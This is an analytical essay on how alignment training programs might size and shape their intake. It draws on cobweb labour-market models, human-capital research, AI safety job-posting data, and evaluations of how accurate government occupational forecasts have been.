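Before the jump in demand, suppose the first equation was wage = 90 − supply. The market was then stable with 40 engineers and a wage of 50. When demand rises, there are still only 40 engineers, so the wage leaps to 80. Each round after that lasts as long as the training does:

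| Round | Supply | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 44.8 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 72.1 |
| 5 | 57.7 | 62.3 |

Supply would hold steady at a wage of about 66.7. Each swing overshoots that level by 80% of the previous miss, so the market slowly settles. With four-year courses, the wage takes 20 years to settle within 5 points of that level. If students reacted more strongly, with the next supply at 1.1 times today's wage, each swing would be larger than the last. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of these swings looks like a spider's web.

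Students in this model follow a real labour-market signal but still go wrong, because the wage at enrolment reflects how many engineers are working now and not the thousands of other students who have seen the same wage. Training programs can make the same mistake. If ten fellowships each respond to a shortage of people who can test AI agents by adding 20 places, employers who wanted 50 people will get 200.

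80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* recommends averaging wages over a number of years. In its example, students who averaged the old wage of 50 and the new one of 80 would expect 65. After one round, supply would be 52 and the wage 68, close to its steady level. But the result depends on how far back students look. Nine years at 50 and one at 80 average to 53, which would bring in only about two more engineers and leave the wage near 78. Averaging protects people from a temporary boom but makes them slow to recognise a permanent change.

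### Do students look ahead?

In a later thesis, Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis of American engineering for 1948–1972, extended it to 1986, and found that the model tracked enrolments accurately over the whole period. Spending on research and development mattered, as did engineers' starting salaries compared with what other graduates earned. Other economists found signs of the same short-sightedness among doctors, accountants and Dutch technical students.

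Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, reached a more favourable view of students. In their model, the wage depends on the stock of engineers and on shifts in demand. The number of new entrants depends on expected career earnings, the attractions of other professions and the previous year's entry. The stock is last year's engineers, minus those who leave, plus the new entrants. According to the National Academies, Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how students form their expectations of future earnings, basing them on current wages only, past wages, estimated future wages, or both past and future wages. They concluded that students look ahead. In their model, fewer new students join engineering when many people are already studying it, a check that is missing from the cobweb model.

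Enrolments also responded strongly to career prospects. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about future conditions than students and employers do. This is perhaps the strongest argument for following the market, because a plausible forecast isn't enough if it is no better than the judgement of people whose own careers are at stake.

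But looking ahead does not make adjustment quick. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, found that the Canadian market for scientists and engineers responded fairly smoothly to a permanent rise in research spending, but took about two to eight years, on top of four years of training, to come within 80% of its final state. After a one-off rise in spending, the number of science graduates rose at first, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long time while the extra graduates worked their way through the market.

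Participants at the National Academies' workshop doubted that the engineering results carry over to doctorates. Most engineering jobs require only a bachelor's degree, while doctoral students have to guess demand much further ahead. They most need to know when demand will turn, but a turning point shows up in the statistics only years later. Students may also overrate their own chances of a great discovery and enter a field even when they know its typical wages are low. That last worry seems to fit alignment research well, since many people enter it hoping to make an unusually large difference.

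The damage a cobweb cycle can do depends largely on how long training takes. A fellowship that misreads the market can adjust with its next cohort, and employers can hire experienced engineers from other fields in the meantime. Immigration played a similar role in American engineering after 1990, when the United States admitted more skilled workers on temporary visas and employers could add engineers within about a year. But for people who enter alignment research through a doctorate, one cycle lasts almost six years.

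### Computer science in 2026

American students may be in the middle of such a swing now. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in a year by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed, and health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that these figures cover only about 46% of institutions, with nearly eight million students, and that final numbers will follow in January.

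The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites AI-driven uncertainty about technology jobs as one influence on this year's enrolment. The enrolment counts cannot confirm this influence because they record what students chose, not why. New limits on federal loans to graduate students also took effect this year, which could explain part of the graduate decline but hardly the similar fall among undergraduates.

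Freeman's model and Ryoo and Rosen's can both explain the decline. Students may be reacting to a poor market for today's graduates, in which case the class of 2030 will be small, its pay will jump and enrolments will recover. Or they may have correctly foreseen that employers will want fewer programmers. A class that is 12% smaller will be too small if companies want 5% fewer graduates in 2030, but still too large if they want 30% fewer. Starting salaries around 2030 should help show which explanation is right, but students choosing a course this year, and alignment programs that expect to recruit from their class, have to decide before then.

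### What alignment vacancies show

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours runs a job board, and its staff tag every posting with the main skills the job requires. The board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, from 540 organisations. Research was the most common tag, on 43% of postings, followed by policy (24.4%), software engineering (20.7%), operations (19.2%), information security (18.7%) and management (14%). Many postings have two or three tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Research and policy appeared together in 11.3%, and research and software engineering in 9.9%.

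Employers of different kinds wanted quite different people:

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

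The four groups make up less than half of all postings because many small companies fit none of them. The AI companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

AI companies placed 18% of all the postings but a surprising 46% of those that called for information security, the work of protecting computer systems and data from attackers. Programs that prepare people for AI safety tend to emphasise research, so one that followed these vacancies would start training security specialists. A program for AI safety as a whole would need to include this training, but one for alignment researchers could reasonably leave it to others because most security jobs are not alignment research.

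Leadership posts differ even more from what the programs teach. Of 349 postings with titles such as "director", "head" or "founder", 52.4% called for management and 8.6% for research. This count probably leaves out many research leads, who may have the title of scientist even though they run a team.

The counts have serious limits as a measure of demand. Many organisations hire through unadvertised closed rounds, especially for senior posts. One posting can cover several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice. The tags give only the main skills, and the board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile. In mid-2024 the board split strategy from operations into its own tag, so operations postings would seem to decline even if employers had changed nothing. Because the shares combine three years, they can't show whether demand for a skill was rising or falling by the end.

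The largest gap is that the postings contain no information about applicants. A skill is scarce when employers want more people than they can find, so research could be the most requested skill and still have far too many candidates. To tell which requested skills are scarce, a program would also need to know how many qualified people applied for each job, how long it stayed open and what the employer finally paid.

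### When a few organisations set demand

Wages and vacancies work best as signals when many employers compete, because one employer's unusual choice then has little effect on the average. Alignment research has few large employers. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public institutions, and much of the apparent public-sector demand for software engineers reflects its hiring plan. Software engineering appears in 23.6% of all 386 postings, but in only 11.7% of those from the other public institutions.

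Funders can have the same effect. The National Academies point out that an increase in federal research grants creates demand for graduate students to staff the projects, which may be unrelated to how many PhDs employers will need afterwards. A philanthropic grant for alignment research can create posts in the same way, and the number of vacancies then depends on whether funding is growing. Suppose a field has 100 posts and loses 10% of its people each year. If funders pay for 30 more posts, employers advertise 40 vacancies that year. If the budget then stays at its new level, they advertise 13 the next year. A program that trained 40 people in response to the first year's vacancies would find jobs for about a third of them.

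Salaries are hard to interpret for a different reason. An AI company hiring a safety researcher competes with its own product teams and those of its rivals, so the salary partly reflects the commercial value of machine learning skills. At a non-profit, the salary depends largely on what donors will accept. Salaries might therefore rise because alignment researchers are scarce, or because AI products are booming or a non-profit has found a new donor. Research that nobody funds also creates no salaries or vacancies, however much it might reduce risk.

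Concentrated demand does make it easier to meet the condition that Ryoo and Rosen set for planners. In American engineering, no official was likely to know more about future hiring than thousands of companies and students did. But a funder that has already decided to pay for 50 more alignment posts in 2028 does know more, and can tell training programs now, two years before the first vacancy appears.

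## The case for training people who can change direction

Even a funder that has committed to 50 alignment posts in 2028 probably can't say what the people in them will work on. Supporters of the third position therefore want programs to concentrate on flexible skills. People who can move between topics also make planning easier, because a program then only needs a good estimate of how many will be needed in total.

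Economists have worked on parts of this argument since the 1960s, mostly by comparing broad education with training for particular jobs.

### General and specific training

In *Investment in Human Capital*, the economist Gary Becker (1994) distinguishes general training from specific training. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist who learns the trade in the army is also useful to steel and aircraft companies. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a new employee learns how the company is organised.

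Becker, who first published this analysis in 1962, used it to work out who pays. In a competitive labour market, general training raises the wage a worker could get anywhere. The firm has to match that wage, so it gets no return on the training and won't pay for it. The trainee pays instead, by accepting less during the training period:

wage during training = value of the work the trainee could otherwise do − full cost of the training

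If a trainee could otherwise do $60,000 of work in a year, and general training costs $20,000 including the trainee's time, the firm pays the trainee $40,000. With specific training, the firm loses its investment if the worker quits, and the worker loses out if the firm lays them off, so Becker concludes that they share both the cost and the return.

The American military broke these rules by paying for general training and then paying its skilled people less than civilian employers did. Those with skills that civilian employers wanted re-enlisted least often. When Becker was writing, well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

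Alignment fellowships also pay people to learn skills that any AI company could use. A non-profit such as MATS may be happy to see its fellows leave for other employers, since its purpose is to supply the field. Becker's theory suggests that a company might pay in order to learn how good the fellows are, which he counts as a specific investment if rivals can't get the same information. Anthropic can learn much more about candidates by working with them for several months than by interviewing them, and it has hired more than a third of its past fellows.

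Becker's general training protects people when one employer stops needing them, but may not when the whole field changes. If every laboratory uses the same software library, skill with that library is general in his sense, but it could lose its value at every laboratory in the same year.

### Schooling and adjustment to change

Schultz argued in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974; an article with the same title followed in 1975) that education pays partly because it helps people adjust to modernisation and economic growth. He used "disequilibrium" to mean a situation in which people's usual way of doing things is no longer the best one, because prices or techniques have changed and they have not yet caught up.

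Farming is the standard example. Where methods have stayed the same for generations, farmers know from experience what to plant and when, and schooling adds little. When a new seed comes on the market, they have to find out about it, judge whether it suits their land and work out how to change the rest of their farming. Huffman (1999), in *Human Capital*, reviewed the research and found considerable evidence that farmers' schooling becomes valuable when technology is changing. He was puzzled that it did not have broader direct effects on farming. That is roughly what one would expect if schooling mainly helps people adjust, but it also means that broad education doesn't make people better at everything.

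Schultz's argument therefore depends on how much change there is. If alignment researchers used the same methods for the next ten years, a program would do better to train specialists. His evidence also comes largely from people with little schooling, and most applicants to alignment fellowships already have degrees. Another year of broad study might do much less for someone with a doctorate than a few years of school did for a farmer.

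### Vocational and general education over a working life

If broad education helps people adjust, its advantage should grow as they get older and their first skills go out of date. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues tested this in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (2015; published in the Journal of Human Resources in 2017), using a 1990s survey of adults' skills and jobs.

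They studied men aged 16 to 65 in 11 European countries with large vocational systems. All the men had finished secondary school and were no longer students. The team left out women because women's employment had changed so much between generations. Their main equation gives the two groups different chances of having a job at 16 and lets the gap change by a fixed amount each year:

gap at a given age = gap at 16 + yearly change × (age − 16)

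At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap closed by 2.1 points every ten years, so it disappeared at about age 49. After that, men with a general education were more likely to be working.

The survey was done only once, so the team was comparing men of 60 with different men of 20. This works only if the older men's experience is a good guide to what the younger men will go through. If general schools used to take only the most able pupils, their older graduates would do well whatever the schools had taught them. When the team adjusted for scores on the survey's literacy and numeracy tests, the crossover moved from age 49 to 54 but did not disappear.

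Men with vocational training might also stop work earlier because physical jobs wear them out. To check this, the team used German census data from 2006, which covered 118,604 men and recorded the last occupation of those without a job. They dropped every occupation in which most workers often had to stand. In the remaining jobs, men with a general education started 13.6 points behind, caught up at age 43 and were 11.5 points ahead by 65.

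Some men may have wanted to retire early, so Hanushek and colleagues looked at Austrian plant closures between 1982 and 1988, which forced people out of work whatever their plans were. They matched 3,417 men who lost their jobs with 21,504 similar men who did not, and followed them for up to ten years. Blue-collar workers kept up their employment better than white-collar workers among men under 50, but worse among men over 50. The Austrian records don't include education, so the comparison relies on blue-collar work, which is only a rough substitute for vocational training.

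A later advantage doesn't necessarily make up for an early loss. Hanushek and colleagues added up career earnings in the three countries with the most apprenticeships, discounting future income by 3% a year. General education came out 24% ahead in Germany and 6% ahead in Denmark, but vocational education came out 8% ahead in Switzerland. They suggest that adaptability was worth less in Switzerland because its economy grew half as fast. That explanation is consistent with Schultz, but three countries are too few to confirm it.

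Two other results make the study weaker evidence for alignment research. In the four countries without large vocational systems, which included the United States, the study found almost no difference between the groups, though Americans may not have known which label fitted their schooling. In German data from 2012, the pattern had become stronger among men who stopped at secondary school but weaker among men with higher education, which most alignment researchers have.

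### How fast technical skills go out of date

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared nearly 23 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was common in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become 20 times more frequent since then. Among advertisements from the same employer for the same kind of job, about 29% listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% in computing and mathematics and under 20% in teaching and law. Python was among the fastest-growing software skills, and Adobe Flash had become obsolete.

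Their model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

earnings in year *t* = pay rate × (skills from college + yearly learning × (*t* − 1)) × (1 − share of tasks replaced each year)^(*t* − 1)

For example, suppose two graduates each leave college with 100 units of skill and learn 10 more each year. One enters a field that replaces 2% of its tasks a year. The other enters a field that pays 30% more for the same skill but replaces 5% of its tasks a year.

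| | Slow-changing field | Fast-changing field |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Tasks replaced each year | 2% | 5% |
| Earnings in year 1 | 100 | 130 |
| Earnings in year 11 | 163 | 156 |

Both people earn more than when they started, but the second has lost a 30% lead.

In American census data for 2009 to 2017, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more by age 50. The advantage for business graduates fell from about 38% to 20%. The relative earnings of graduates in the natural and social sciences rose with age, partly because many of the natural scientists went on to graduate school.

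These figures give only limited support to the case for broad education. Computer scientists and engineers still earned a third more at 50, so a student who avoided those subjects for fear that their skills would become obsolete would, on average, have earned less.

Deming and Noray also found that the decline depends on the job rather than the degree. People with other degrees who took technical jobs started with an advantage of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within ten years, while computer scientists and engineers who worked outside technical jobs saw their advantage grow. A mathematician who moves into alignment research will therefore probably have to replace skills about as often as a colleague with a machine learning degree. Experienced workers also need new skills, which about 41% of computing and engineering advertisements asked for, whether the job was for beginners or for people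 with 12 or more years of experience.

The finding about who leaves is more worrying for programs that recruit for general ability. Graduates who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in a technical job at 24, but no more likely by 40. In the model, fast learners gain most in fields where their learning can accumulate, so they have more reason to leave a field where skills keep becoming obsolete. Alignment programs could lose such people too, although a wish to reduce risk from AI may keep some of them in the field even when other work pays more.

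### The price of a slower start

The main argument for specific training is that people can start useful work sooner. Vocational graduates in the European survey were more likely to have jobs when young. Hanushek and colleagues trust this result less than the later change, because the two groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure.

Suppose a narrow alignment course takes three months and a broad one takes nine. When the field changes topic, graduates of the narrow course need eight months to retrain, and graduates of the broad course need two. If the topic never changes, the narrow course's graduates get six more months of work. After one change, the two groups are even, and after two, the broad course's graduates are six months ahead.

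Training people who can change direction still requires a forecast, although an easier one. A program doesn't have to predict the next topic, but it must judge how often people will need to retrain and which abilities will help them do it faster. If it expects a change every year and the field then stays with one topic for five years, it will have delayed everyone's start without any benefit.

People with broad skills still need retraining, and somebody has to pay for it. In the European survey, 37% of men with a general education had received some career-related training in the past year, compared with 30% of those with a vocational one. Hanushek and colleagues could not tell whether general education had made people more adaptable or had made further training cheaper for them. In either case, a program that teaches broad skills but provides no later retraining would miss much of the benefit.

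At least one example suggests that retraining can be quick. After Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash, demand for Flash programmers soon collapsed. According to a 2019 study that Deming and Noray cite, those programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other technical skills. They could stay programmers, though, while an interpretability researcher who moves into biosecurity would have to learn a different science.

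### Choosing able people or teaching them to adapt

A program that admits quick learners will produce graduates who can change direction even if it teaches them nothing. In the European survey, men with higher test scores were more likely to stay employed as they got older, whichever kind of education they had. They were also more likely to have chosen a general education.

Alignment programs have the same problem when they judge their own results. Over 65% of the people in Anthropic's fellowship have published work from it, but this doesn't show how much the fellowship improved them, because some would have published anyway. To measure this, organisers could compare the last applicants they admitted with the first ones they rejected. They would have to wait until the field had changed topic at least once, because publishing on the topic someone trained for doesn't show that they can change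 direction.

Research taste is probably the most valuable flexible skill, but it is very hard to measure. Suppose a researcher with good taste succeeds on one project in three, which would be a great rate, and an ordinary researcher succeeds on one in five. After ten projects, which could easily take several years, the researcher with good taste will typically have about three successes, but the ordinary researcher has nearly a one in three chance of getting at least three by luck. A three-month fellowship that produces one paper can't reliably tell them apart, so it can't easily measure whether its teaching improved anyone's taste.

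Mentors may be able to teach fellows to choose experiments well, because they can criticise a fellow's reasons for choosing an experiment long before they see the result. But the mentor's opinion is then the only measure of the fellow's judgment, and mentors in alignment disagree about which research is worth doing.

AI systems may also take over some of this judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that on problems where public benchmarks already defined success, automated researchers did no better when they started from human ideas.

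### The Anthropic Residency

The Anthropic Residency, which was recruiting in November 2026, puts this third position into practice. It is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. They need no background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

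Anthropic (2026) argues that as models improve, success in AI research depends more and more on setting a good agenda and knowing which questions deserve the effort. It thinks many senior people from other quantitative subjects can already do this well, so it plans to recruit them and teach them about AI through mentors, talks and private study. Its position has changed somewhat. In an earlier residency advertisement, it also welcomed experts from other technical fields, but required them to understand the basics of deep learning and be able to implement them.

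The Residency mostly selects for judgement instead of teaching it. Even if the Residency succeeds, a program for new graduates couldn't copy it, because new graduates haven't spent 15 years choosing research problems. It is a way to move experienced people into alignment research, and their number is limited.

A trainee's age may matter less than it seems. Huffman uses a simple model to show that people should normally invest in education early, because they then have more years to use it. The advantage of starting early depends on how long the knowledge lasts. If a skill loses 5% of its value each year, someone with ten working years left gets less than half as much from it as someone with forty. If it loses 40% a year, they get almost the same, because the skill is nearly worthless after ten years. When skills go out of date that fast, a program loses little by training a 55-year-old instead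 of someone younger.

It is harder to say whether judgement carries over from one field to another. A mathematician who has spent twenty years seeing which approaches fail may be excellent at choosing which theorem to try to prove, but that experience may be little help in deciding whether a strange result in a language model is a discovery or a bug. Anthropic hedges against this by having its own researchers outline the problems that residents work on. This makes a good start more likely, but a resident could then do well without ever using the ability the company chose them for.

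Anthropic recruits some specialists for what they know about their own fields, so they don't have to change direction. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post lasts four months and is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law who have a doctorate or equivalent research experience. Fellows test and improve the company's models on hard questions in their own subjects, which the company says takes judgement that experts spend years building.

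MATS takes a slower approach with its Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months. MATS says the basic problems often take years of concentrated effort. Both organisations could be right if an outsider can learn enough in six weeks to begin useful work but needs much longer to set a good agenda.

### How people from other sciences have fared

The evidence that scientists from other fields do well in alignment research is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic says that many of today's senior AI researchers, including many of its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. Sara Price, who leads its Alignment Training team and may mentor residents, has a background in data science. OpenAI ran a six-month residency for technical researchers from other fields, so the idea is not new. But neither company, in describing its residency, compares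 how well people from different fields did.

A list of successful people leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it can make a background look like better preparation than it is. Suppose 400 people trained in physics and 50 trained in machine learning tried to enter the field, and 20 of the physicists and 10 of the machine learning group became senior researchers at a company. The company would have twice as many senior researchers from physics, even though the success rate was 5% for physicists and 20% for the machine learning group.

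Machine learning is also a young field, as Anthropic points out. Twenty years ago an employer could find plenty of physicists but few people with doctorates in modern machine learning, so many of today's senior researchers had to come from other fields. They had years to learn the subject while it was small. A physicist who arrives now has to catch up with a much larger field, though AI tools may make that quicker.

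Applications for the Anthropic Residency closed on 22 November 2026, so this round has no results yet. The residency's first graduates will probably be too few to compare by field. The larger fellowships already know what their applicants studied. If they published how many people from each field applied, got in and were still doing alignment research three years later, programs could at least check whether physicists and mathematicians do as well as the anecdotes suggest.

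## How accurate national and company forecasts have been

The three positions first disagree about how accurate past forecasts have been. A program can plan around forecasts if similarly detailed ones, looking equally far ahead, have usually been close, but it might as well follow present demand if they were hardly better than assuming that nothing would change. Governments have published forecasts by occupation since the 1950s, so there are plenty to check.

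### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, which averages the errors after expressing each as a percentage of the actual number. The average can treat all occupations equally or give more weight to large ones. If forecasts are off by 5% for an occupation with 10,000 workers and by 95% for one with 100, the plain average is 50%, but the average weighted by size is about 6%. A finance ministry would probably care about the weighted average, while someone who runs a course for the smaller occupation should care about the plain one.

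Analysts often call a forecast accurate if its average error is below 10%, or if its figures for at least half of the occupations are within 10% of the actual numbers. These standards are rather arbitrary. If an occupation's size hardly changes, anyone can get within 10% by copying today's figure. A better test compares the forecast with a naive rule that takes a few minutes to apply, such as "every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs" or "the past trend continues".

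### Broad groups and narrow occupations

Hughes (1994), in *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries*, collected the errors from four countries, using the plain average. These are some of the results:

| Forecast | Detailed occupations | Average error | Broad groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | 9 | 6% |
| United States, 1970–80 | 64 | 22% | 9 | 7% |
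| United States, 1980–90 | 131 | 21% | 8 | 9% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 79 | 12% | 20 | 7% |
| France, 1966–70 | 105 | 10% | 16 | 6% |
| Netherlands, 1987–92 | 73 | 23% | – | – |

The forecasts for broad groups all meet the 10% standard, but most of the detailed ones fail it badly. The American forecast for 1960–75 was more than 20% off for about a third of the detailed occupations. Its errors ran from −43% (too low) to +136% (too high) for those occupations, compared with −7% to +10% for the nine broad groups. The Dutch forecasters looked just five years ahead, yet their errors ran from −75% to +138%.

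The American figures may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. The forecasts covered 162 occupations, but the census then changed its definitions, and only 76 remained similar enough to check. Statisticians are probably most likely to redefine the occupations that are changing fastest, which are also the hardest to forecast.

Hughes attributed about half of the rise in average error to the larger number of occupations. Using more occupations raises the average error mainly because errors cancel when forecasters add occupations together. If someone predicts that the alignment field will have 100 interpretability researchers and 100 people who test AI agents, and it ends up with 60 and 140, the predicted total is right, but the forecast for interpretability researchers is 67% too high and the one for testers is 29% too low.

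If the errors are independent, the size of this effect is easy to work out. For a group of *n* occupations of equal size, each with a typical error of *s*:

typical error for the group = *s* ÷ √*n*

If 25 occupations each have a typical error of 20%, the group's typical error is only 4%. In practice it would be larger, because a recession or boom pushes many occupations the same way, so their errors don't cancel.

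Narrow occupations are also small, so a few decisions can change them a lot. If 40 people work in some branch of alignment research, one company can increase the branch by a quarter by hiring ten more. No national forecaster has tried to predict an occupation that small.

The error also grows when planners use a jobs forecast to set the number of training places. In the earlier worked example, planners expected an industry to need 9,000 graduates, 5,160 of whom already worked there, so they planned to train 3,840. If the forecast of 9,000 was 21% too high, the industry needed only about 7,440 graduates, about 2,280 of them new, and the planners would have trained 68% too many. With an error of 6%, they would have trained about 15% too many.

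Planners may be able to manage with less precise forecasts. Dutch forecasters described the prospects for each occupation as "poor", "moderate", "reasonable" or "good", and Hughes thought that knowing the direction of change could be very useful by itself. But this helps only if forecasters get the direction right more often than a naive rule would.

### Did the forecasts beat "no change"?

Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, measured the accuracy of forecasts that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made from 1988 data. For nine broad groups of occupations, the average error was 5.9%, compared with 13.8% for a rule that continued past growth. For 338 detailed occupations, the average error was 45.2%, or 15.0% when weighted by size, so the largest percentage errors were in small occupations.

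They also calculated a dissimilarity index, which measures how well a forecast captures the mix of jobs even if the total is wrong:

dissimilarity = ½ × sum over all occupations of |forecast share − actual share|

The result is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation for the forecast mix to match the real one. For the detailed occupations it was 7.6%. If the bureau had assumed that every occupation would keep its 1988 share, it would have been 8.4%, which is how much the mix actually changed over the twelve years. The forecast's error was therefore less than a tenth smaller than the error from assuming no change.

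Only 6 of the 20 occupations that the bureau expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did, though picking at random would have gotten about one right. Of the 67 occupations it predicted would be in the top fifth for growth, 32 were, but 6 ended up in the bottom fifth.

One accurate figure in these forecasts was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. The bureau predicted a labour force of 141.1 million, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. But the Census Bureau had projected too small a population, and the labour forecasters had expected too large a share of it to work. With the correct population, they would have predicted 144.7 million. A program that forecasts one year's hiring exactly right should therefore still check whether its assumptions were right.

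The bureau now tests itself against a naive rule as a matter of routine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that for occupations the rule is "no change in shares". The newest test, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, and three earlier ones gave these results:

| Period | Growth forecast | Actual growth | Broad groups: forecast error | Broad groups: no change | Detailed occupations: forecast error | Detailed occupations: no change |
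|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 6.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 8.1 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 8.7 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 9.6 | 11.5 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The errors here are sums of differences in share, in percentage points, and are not halved as they are in the dissimilarity index. There is no test for 2010–20 because the pandemic distorted employment in 2020. The treatment of changes in job definitions varied between tests, so small differences between periods mean little.

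The bureau's forecasts had less error than the naive rule's every time, by 14% to 30% for broad groups but only 4% to 8% for detailed occupations. More detailed forecasts are therefore less accurate and also lose most of their advantage over the naive rule.

This matters for the choice between the first two positions because a program that follows present demand in effect assumes that the present mix of jobs will last until its trainees start work. American forecasters with detailed models and excellent data have beaten that assumption by only a small margin when predicting narrow occupations over ten years. The comparison is a little unfair to both positions, since a fellowship needs the present mix to last only about a year, and a planner who knows one industry well may do better than a bureau that must cover hundreds of occupations.

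Occupations' shares of employment also leave out errors in forecasting total employment, which were often the larger problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2006–16 attributes the gap between forecast and actual growth to the recession, since the bureau's forecasters assume full employment in the final year. An occupation with 100,000 workers that grew at the average rate would have added 3,600 jobs, rather than the 10,400 implied by the forecast. A course that relied on the forecast could therefore have trained far too many people even if the forecast of the occupation's share was exactly right.

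The Bureau of Labor Statistics has done well at forecasting whether occupations will grow or decline, partly because most grow. For 2014–24, it was right for 19 of 22 broad groups (86%). Only four groups declined, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for 18. Forecasting which occupations will grow faster than the whole economy is harder. For 2008–18, the bureau got this right for 52% of detailed occupations. For 2012–22, its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports 67%, but for broad groups.

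Forecasts for the two groups closest to alignment research had mixed results. Those for computing and mathematics were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in all four periods. Those for the life, physical and social sciences were less accurate than "no change" in three of the four, though by no more than two hundredths of a percentage point.

### Are forecasts improving?

In *The quality of BLS projections*, Rosenthal (1999) concluded that the bureau had forecast broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. He was an associate commissioner there, so he had no obvious reason to be harsh. Hughes was slightly more hopeful because American forecasters had covered more occupations without a larger average error, but the later error of 45.2% across 338 occupations undermines that argument.

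Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, used a different measure. The bureau's forecasts for the 2000s explained 16.3% of the variation in how fast occupations grew relative to the workforce, and its next set, for 2010 to 2019, explained 25.6%. The forecasts seem to have improved, but two decades are too few to be sure.

Atalay then added a published estimate of how easily computers could take over each occupation, which raised the second figure to more than a third. So the bureau had missed useful information. But he worked out how to combine the two forecasts after the results were in, which a planner in 2010 could not have done.

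New technology has caused errors in both directions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), the bureau expected in 1963 that airlines would hire more slowly because supersonic planes would carry more passengers with the same crews. Few of these planes entered service. The bureau's forecasts for 2000 overestimated automation in many occupations, which employed more people than expected. In 2010 it forecast that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, but the number fell by almost half.

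Data science is the most relevant example for alignment. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) reports that data scientist jobs grew by 553%, when the bureau had projected 23%. Some of that growth probably came from employers giving a new title to people who already analysed data. A university that had planned its student places from the forecast would still have missed most of the growth.

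The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually adjusts its forecasts for new technology only when it has convincing evidence. It says this caution has generally worked because businesses take time to adopt new tools, though it now accepts that AI could make technical progress faster than in the past. This caution keeps the average error low because most predicted technological changes arrive late, but it guarantees a large error for the few occupations that do change quickly.

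### How errors grow with time

Australian forecasts allow a closer look at the forecast horizon. Meagher and Pang (2011), in *Labour Market Forecasting, Reliability and Workforce Development*, evaluated a system that their own research centre had run for more than 15 years. These are the average errors, weighted by size, of one forecast made from 2001–02 data:

| Level of detail | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 6 years ahead | 8 years ahead |
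|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 occupations | 7.9% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 81 occupations | 4.6% | 9.7% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| 9 occupations | 2.1% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 9.4% |

The first and third columns roughly match the time horizons for planning a fellowship and a doctorate, respectively. Much of the apparent one-year error may be measurement noise, because the official employment survey is only a sample. When Meagher and Pang drew random figures to imitate its sampling error, the results differed from the published figures by an average of 7.1% across the 340 occupations.

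The system also beat extrapolated trends across 158 industries. Its error was 5.0% one year ahead, against 6.8% for the best trend, and 15.6% eight years ahead, against 20.1%. The comparison covered only industries, so it doesn't show whether the occupational forecasts would have beaten "no change in shares".

The best trend used nine years of past data, and its error after eight years was 20.1%. With only three years of data, the error rose to 29.5%, because a short run of figures contains more noise. Extending a trend from recent alignment vacancies would therefore be less reliable, since the field has few years of comparable data.

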